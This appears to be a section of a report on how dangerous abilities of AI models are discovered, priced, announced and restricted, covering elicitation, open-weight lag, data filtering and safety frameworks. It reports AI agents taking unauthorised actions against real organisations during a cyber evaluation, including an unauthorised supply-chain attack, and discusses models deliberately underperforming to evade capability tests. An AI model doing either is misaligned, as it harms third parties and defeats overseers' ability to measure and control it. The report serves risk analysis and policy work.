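| Chance per trial (q) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
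|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10 million | 10% | 67% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1% | 10% | 67% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.1% | 1% | 11% | 67% |

If the number of trials grows tenfold each year, making an ability ten times rarer delays its discovery by only one year. An ability with a q of one in 10 million reaches even odds of discovery in the second year, and one with a q of one in a billion reaches them in the fourth. If people ran a steady million trials a year instead, the first ability would reach even odds after about seven years and the second after about 700.

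Nobody knows q, and a year without a discovery does little to narrow it down. Suppose a developer considers the five values in the table equally likely. The chance of discovery in the first year is then 35%. If that year passes without a discovery, the larger values become less plausible, but the second year brings ten times as many trials. The chance of discovery in the second year is therefore 32%, almost as high as in the first.

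The developer can learn more by running its own search, but it needs many more trials than outsiders will run. Suppose it wants to be 95% sure that outsiders' next 10 million trials have at most a 10% chance of success. Then q, the chance of success per trial, must be below about one in 95 million. By the 3/K rule, the developer would need about 285 million failed trials, 28 times as many as the outsiders will run. Jones and colleagues' method can reduce the number of trials needed, because it uses near misses as well as successes.

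The model leaves out several things that would change the predicted dates. Many people try the same prompts, and repeated trials add less than new ones, so the real N is smaller than a simple count. But q can rise over time. Panfilov and colleagues' capability-gap curve indicates that attacks on an unchanged target succeed more often as the attacking models improve. Better probing models may likewise propose more useful tests.

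The first to find the ability may be a defender, such as the developer. If the developer runs a quarter of all trials and each trial is equally likely to find the ability, the developer has a one-in-four chance of finding it first.

### How fast the price of a search falls

The number of trials could grow tenfold with no extra spending if the price of a trial fell tenfold. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated how fast the price of achieving a given benchmark score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price per token available at the time, and focused on models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

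The price of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold a year on AIME maths problems (5.3 to 25.9). The estimate for the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified was 4.7-fold, but it used only 13 data points and had an interval of 0.7 to 32, so the price may not have fallen at all. The paper's overall estimate is a 5- to 10-fold fall a year. Better algorithms account for about a threefold fall a year, and cheaper hardware and competition account for the rest.

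Epoch AI, a research organisation, has since estimated a faster fall in prices. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls 13-fold a year across five benchmarks of maths, science and games. For example, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. Prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new, by 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years.

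*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports a much slower fall. Its index covers the whole market, not only the cheapest way to reach a given score. The price per token at a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. But a model may use more tokens for the same task, so a lower price per token does not guarantee a cheaper result. The revised paper withdraws an earlier result on the price per completed task, because the data cannot distinguish a rise from a fall.

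The problem is that the token counts were measured in the summer of 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to all the earlier months. The data also include only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch AI identified as the cheapest way to reach some level of performance, so they can't be used to test the 13-fold estimate. The cheapest route is more relevant to a searcher, who doesn't have to pay for an average model when a cheaper one works as well.

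The faster estimates may not apply to obscure abilities. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, Epoch AI's full report acknowledges that developers may tune models for popular benchmarks. Developers don't tune models for an ability nobody has thought of, so cheap models may acquire it later than benchmark scores suggest.

### One target or any target

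These rapid price falls come from new models that match older ones for less money. In Zhu's data, the posted prices of models already on sale fell by only about 7% a year.

A search uses a model to propose trials, a target to run them on and often a judge. The searcher can replace the proposing model and the judge with cheaper ones as they appear, but can replace the target only if any model with the ability will do. That might be true for a criminal who wants a particular kind of help. Someone who wants to know what one specific model can do has to keep paying that model's price.

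The table shows how the cost of a search changes over two years if it starts at $1 million today. The last column adds a laboratory check whose cost stays at $100,000.

| How the price falls | Search after two years | Search and laboratory check |
|---|---|---|
| 7% a year (same commercial model, Zhu) | $870,000 | $970,000 |
| 40% a year (market-wide, per token, Zhu) | $360,000 | $460,000 |
| 5-fold a year (low end, Gundlach and colleagues) | $40,000 | $140,000 |
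| 10-fold a year (high end, Gundlach and colleagues) | $10,000 | $110,000 |
| 13-fold a year (Roodman and Bye) | $5,900 | $105,900 |

Searching for an ability that only the newest models have can become more expensive from one year to the next. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer. But once a model reaches a new ability, the price of that ability starts to fall, and Roodman and Bye's figures suggest that it falls very quickly at first. High prices therefore delay the discovery of a frontier ability by months rather than years.

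### When the cost can approach zero

In the $1 million example, the laboratory check starts at 9% of the total cost. After two years, it makes up 71% if search prices fall fivefold a year, and 91% if they fall tenfold. The search becomes 25 to 100 times cheaper, but the whole discovery becomes only 8 to 10 times cheaper. However far computing prices fall, the discovery will still cost at least $100,000, the price of the laboratory check.

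That floor assumes that the search sends one candidate to the laboratory and the candidate is right. If five look equally promising, checking them all costs $500,000. Cheaper computing makes more screening affordable, which can reduce the number of candidates sent to the laboratory if the judge is good enough to tell them apart.

The two cheapest systems so far show how much human checking can add to the cost of a search. GEPA's prompt searches cost about $14 a task, with software scoring the answers. If that price fell 5- to 10-fold a year, the same search would cost between 14 and 56 cents after two years, and the only other expense would be preparing the task. At the same rate, the cost of ACD's search of GPT-4o would fall from $450 to between $4.50 and $18, but getting one crowd worker's opinion on each of its 1,330 tasks would still cost about $330.

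Discovery can cost almost nothing when software can do every step, including checking the results, and the searcher can use the cheapest model available. The cost stays well above zero if someone has to grow cells, an expert has to read the answers, or the target's owner closes accounts that look suspicious.

Cheaper trials also don't help when the target lacks the ability. METR (2026) points out that the least spending needed to reach a given score is finite only if the model can reach that score. Lower prices don't give a model a missing ability, but a new model may suddenly have it. A forecast that treats q as constant will miss that change, so a developer has to make a new forecast for every new model.

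A frontier result can also start out so expensive that most people can't afford it for a while, even if its price falls quickly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* gives the hypothetical example of the first AI system able to replicate the web interface for a complex economic model, at a cost of $50,000. If the price fell 5- to 10-fold a year, the article's rough estimate for a given capability, the same result would cost $500 to $2,000 after two years.

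### When a failed search limits the risk

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains when a developer that searches and finds nothing can conclude that other people will find nothing either. The developer uses a *bounding adversary*, a red team at least as capable as the people it is worried about, to stand in for them. If the red team can't get a dangerous result from the model, those people probably can't either.

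Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber the lone terrorists who might try to misuse the model, and each is probably more skilled. The argument requires comparing the labour and skill on each side, which is easier than estimating q. The developer doesn't need to know how rare the ability is if it can show that its search was better than any the attackers could run.

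The contractors also have to get the model to perform as well as it can. They can use prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning, but Redwood Research gives several mundane reasons why fine-tuning may fall short. Human demonstrations may be mediocre, or may teach the model a way of working that doesn't suit it. On one set of research tasks, AI agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as human experts did, so training an agent to copy the experts could lower its score. A developer may also be unable to afford enough good demonstrations.

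A model that deliberately underperforms could make the search harder still. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the other five. If the model underperforms on only one of the test tasks, the training would not correct this, and the developer would conclude that the model couldn't do that task.

Experiments with password-locked models can show whether an elicitation method works, but only up to a level of performance that researchers have already seen, because researchers can't hide an ability they don't know how to bring out. This is a serious limit for undiscovered abilities, since the experiments provide the least evidence about the abilities that are hardest to elicit.

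The comparison between the red team and attackers also goes out of date. Redwood Research restricts its argument to stationary deployments, in which the model and its surroundings stay fixed, but other people keep publishing better scaffolds and training methods. The contractors should keep pace with the terrorists because they can read the same publications, though the developer has to repeat the test as methods improve.

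Under the time-to-discovery model, if outside trials grow tenfold a year, a developer that has searched 28 times as much as outsiders will lose its lead in roughly a year and a half. It will lose the lead sooner if outsiders' methods also improve.

Repeating the test is useful only if the developer can still act on the result, which requires that the weights haven't been published or stolen. An open model's red team would have to match the skill of everyone who might improve the model later. Redwood Research doubts that any developer can assemble a red team as capable as the entire machine-learning research community.

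The developer of an open model therefore has to rely on a forecast made before release. The forecast must cover methods that nobody has invented yet, and a 100-fold error in q would move the expected date of discovery by about two years.

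## Announcing an ability and restricting access to it

A developer that finds a dangerous ability before release can keep quiet about it, or announce it and control who may use it. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each found that one of their new models was unusually good at hacking, and both announced the ability.

### Anthropic's Mythos models

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a selected group of technology and cybersecurity companies. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), the company would not release the model publicly until safeguards were in place for its most dangerous abilities.

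*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks. Its security skills came from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. The training data may still have contained a lot about security, since programmers often discuss bugs and how to fix them. But the model gained the ability without anyone aiming for it, so a developer can't rule out such an ability by checking what it trained a model to do.

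Anthropic's staff first measured the ability by having the model look for unknown flaws in real software and write exploits for them. An exploit is a program that uses a flaw to do something harmful, such as taking control of a computer. As Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, explain, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough at the time. Researchers soon supplied two harder ones:

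- ExploitBench uses 41 flaws, all since repaired, in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Mythos Preview gained full control of that software in 21 cases. No other model managed it even once in the same scaffold, though one did so twice in a proprietary scaffold.
- ExploitGym uses 898 repaired flaws in widely used programs. With two hours for each task and some security defences switched off, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's leading model two months earlier, did so in 15.

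In one ExploitBench case, the model used a plan that one of the benchmark's creators and another expert had discussed and dismissed as too complex. Human experts' sense of what is practical is therefore an unreliable guide to what a model might do.

On 9 June, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Claude Fable 5, the version for the general public, passes risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers access to Claude Mythos 5, which has some of the safeguards lifted.

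Passing a risky request to a weaker model has an advantage over training a strong one to refuse, because someone who persuades the weaker model, Opus 4.8, to answer gets only what it can do. To reach the stronger ability, an attacker has to keep the software from flagging the request as risky. But the ability is still in the public product, and anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the rerouting.

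Anthropic repeated the arrangement in September. Its *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model. Fable 5.1 is for general use, and Mythos 5.1 is available only through the company's trusted access programmes, according to Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. Mythos 5.1's safeguards allow work in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

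### OpenAI's Astra

Before Astra, OpenAI said it was already planning as though each new model could reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities. A model at that level can, for example, develop working attacks on well-defended systems through flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached the higher "Critical" level. OpenAI had concluded this the night before, after several days of tests. On 1 September, after further tests, it confirmed the rating, its first at this level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

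The phrase "with the right tools and access" means the rating describes what Astra can do under good elicitation, not in an ordinary chat.

OpenAI gives only a small group full access to Astra's cyber abilities, and the public version refuses advanced requests. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may mistake legitimate work for misuse, and may slow or stop long tasks unrelated to security. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the flagged action, but when a program uses Astra through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops.

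### What an announcement tells attackers

The argument against announcing an ability is that people who hear about it know what to look for. In the formula for discovery cost, an announcement raises q, the chance that one trial reveals the ability.

Suppose a searcher suspects that a model has one of 50 harmful abilities and divides the trials equally among them. A trial aimed at the right ability has a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding. If each trial costs ten cents and checking is free, the search costs $50,000 on average. If the developer announces which ability the model has, the average cost falls to $1,000.

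That fifty-fold saving applies only if the searcher hasn't already guessed which ability to look for. Hacking was an obvious guess, since AISI had been testing models for it since 2023 and OpenAI had publicly said it expected the ability to grow. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI was already finalising a similar model for limited release, according to a source who spoke to Axios. Within about a month, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated multi-step attacks.

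Anthropic's announcement therefore probably gave attackers little information about where to look. It may have given more to other developers, who learned that better training in coding and autonomy could be enough to produce a model that is good at hacking. Nobody has measured either effect, which would require knowing what attackers and rival companies would have done without the announcement.

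The restrictions also made the announcement less risky. Between April and June, outsiders knew about the ability but had no public version of the model to search. From June, they could search Fable 5, a public version with safeguards. Announcing an ability of a model already on sale without safeguards would be much more dangerous, especially if its weights were public.

A developer can also announce an ability without publishing the prompts or scaffold that bring it out, so others still have to find them. The 2026 announcements described what the models could do but left out instructions for getting past the safeguards.

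A developer has more reason to stay silent about an ability that nobody else has thought of. If it found that a model was good at some unusual kind of fraud, announcing this might give criminals the idea. The two cyber releases can't show how large that risk is, because people had already thought of hacking.

### What defenders gained

Anthropic used the restricted period to give defenders a head start through a programme called Project Glasswing. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among its members, along with more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic provided $100 million worth of model use and gave $4 million to organisations that maintain open-source projects. Members were meant to find and fix flaws in their own code before this or a similar model became widely available.

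These figures measure what Anthropic contributed. A better measure of success would be the number of serious flaws the members repaired that attackers would otherwise have exploited, but that number is much harder to establish. Still, the members could not have prepared this way if Anthropic had kept the model secret.

Outsiders could also check the company's claims. AISI tested Mythos Preview in April and found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers directed it to and gave it network access. The institute judged the model a step up from earlier ones. Anthropic itself ran the Claude models on ExploitBench, but the benchmark's creators then verified the results and transcripts.

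AISI's independent tests also have limits. Its simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there may not carry over to a well-guarded company. But AISI also says it may underestimate what models can do in general, because it often cannot fine-tune them, uses less computing power than it could, and does not always build a special scaffold.

Testing such a model can itself cause harm. During a cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents at AISI took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October, AISI published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack (an attack on the software or suppliers that a target relies on). The institute had also found in simulations that Astra engaged in such activity more often than earlier OpenAI models. Restricting access keeps a model away from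 malicious customers but does not prevent it from causing harm during approved testing.

### The adaptation buffer

Restricting access to one company's model can only delay attackers, because other developers catch up. AISI calls this delay the *adaptation buffer*, the time between when defenders know of an ability, or expect it, and when malicious people can make practical use of it. During that time, governments and companies can fix software, tighten rules and put the ability to beneficial use.

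Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that policy should make the most of the time before dangerous abilities spread, instead of trying to prevent their spread forever. The newest models need enormous computing clusters, which governments can track. But a fixed level of ability gets cheaper every year, so efforts to contain it would have to become steadily more invasive and would still become less effective. She suggests using the time to help operators of critical infrastructure improve their security, build defensive tools with the best models, and plan how to recover from large attacks.

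Toner gives two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the spread of an ability, for example by keeping the newest models private for a while, and forecasters can give earlier warning. OpenAI gave such a warning in August when it announced that Astra might be at the Critical level, more than three weeks before it confirmed the rating.

The buffer normally ends, at the latest, when an open-weight model acquires the ability. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated how long that takes by comparing two leading Chinese models with older closed ones. It used 70 short tasks and several longer simulations, including a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours:

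| Open-weight model | Performance on the short tasks | Performance on the 32-step attack | Cost of a long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier | About $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier | $1.19 |

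A run of the same length (100 million tokens) cost about $85 with either Opus model. On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. An ability that reaches open models can therefore become much cheaper to use and also lose its safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI's testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

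Other estimates of the lag are similar. In June, a senior AISI official said that open models might be only five to seven months behind (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). The institute says its July results probably understate what the open models can do, because its staff made no special effort to elicit their best performance. The true lag may therefore be somewhat shorter.

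Adding four to seven months to the April announcement of Mythos Preview gives a date between August and November 2026. AISI warns against such predictions because the jump in ability with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 was among the largest it had seen, and open models may take longer to match it. Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model from China, still trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks in a preliminary assessment by AISI and its American counterpart. Cheng and colleagues predicted in May that models as capable as Mythos would be widely available in 6 to 12 months, or between November 2026 and May 2027.

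When an ability is obscure, the buffer can run out before anyone knows it has started. Suppose open models trail by five months. If a developer finds a dangerous ability on the day it releases a model and announces it at once, defenders have five months to prepare. If nobody notices the ability for three months, they have two. If nobody notices it for six, open models may already have it by the time anyone gives a warning.

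Better elicitation can have the same effect. Toner worries that someone might develop techniques that suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. The time between one model and the next protects defenders only against abilities that need a new model. If a new scaffold made an open model much better at hacking, defenders would have no time to prepare, because the model would already be on thousands of computers.

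### Leaving the ability out

If *data filtering*, the removal of harmful material before training, keeps a model from learning a dangerous ability, no search can find that ability in the model.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested the idea by training language models without text on biology topics that could help someone cause harm. The models matched unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks but did poorly on a proxy test for knowledge of biological threats. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on harmful text, but the models still resisted after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens.

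AISI, which took part in that research, says in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that filtering can be more than ten times as effective against this kind of fine-tuning as defences that developers add after training. People can undo those later defences in minutes with a few dozen examples. Fine-tuning could unlock password-locked models quickly because they still had the ability, whereas a filtered model has to learn the material from scratch.

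However, the attack used in *Deep Ignorance* was inexpensive. By a common rule of thumb (six operations per parameter for each token), training a seven-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens would take about nine hours on one H100 processor running at 40% of its peak speed, which would cost less than $30 at $3 an hour. A well-funded group could afford far more training if it could obtain enough harmful text. Filtering also can't stop a model from using dangerous information that it gets from a prompt or a search tool.

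The evidence is more mixed for models that work with proteins or DNA rather than language. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering was effective and selective in open-weight protein models, but that its effects did not necessarily last after fine-tuning. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* found that fine-tuning could quickly restore excluded knowledge in some cases. Some of the relevant information also seemed to be in the models already, where a simple statistical test could detect it. The models may have learned part of the excluded knowledge from related material that developers left in the training data.

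Restoring knowledge that was filtered out of an open biological model takes technical skill, which coding agents could supply. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes this as one way language models weaken safeguards on such models. It concludes that filtering slows or deters adversaries but does not block them.

Filtering would be harder still to apply to hacking. A developer can leave most writing on dangerous pathogens out of the training data without harming a model's ability to write a letter or fix a program. But Mythos Preview's hacking abilities grew out of its coding and reasoning skills, which customers pay for. If being good enough at programming makes a model good at finding flaws, removing texts about hacking may achieve little. AISI lists the link between training data and the harmful abilities that emerge from it as an open problem.

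Like monitoring, filtering works only against dangers that somebody has foreseen, since a developer has to decide what to remove.

### What the safety rules require

Whether a developer discovers an ability in time depends partly on how thoroughly it is required to search. Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must use up-to-date elicitation methods, such as better scaffolds, more computing power, prompt engineering and fine-tuning, and must at least match what realistic misusers could do.

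The Code also requires signatories to leave a safety margin for abilities that their tests missed and for improvements after release. They must update their report to the EU's AI Office if something such as new tools, further training or better ways of testing seriously undermines the report's conclusions. For their most capable models, they normally have to update it at least every six months.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats any single round of elicitation as a lower limit on what a model can do, because scaffolds and other techniques keep improving. Under the framework, testers should use the best scaffolds available and a version of the model that almost never refuses, and should also try fine-tuning if OpenAI plans to publish the weights. OpenAI promises to watch for better methods and reassess its tests as needed, but sets no deadline.

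The framework also applies before release. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that the framework requires extra safeguards during development for a model that has reached the Critical level or that OpenAI expects to reach it. Most companies' policies appear to have no such rule for models used only internally. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the early evidence about Astra as one reason to strengthen monitoring and containment throughout training.

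Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024 and since replaced, called for a full new assessment after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no better way to measure how much those improvements added.

Open-weight models took about six months to catch up on AISI's cyber tasks. A developer that tested a model at release and again six months later could therefore discover a dangerous ability just as open models were acquiring it. To give defenders time to prepare, the developer would have to test more often, or test again whenever someone published a substantially better scaffold or attack method.
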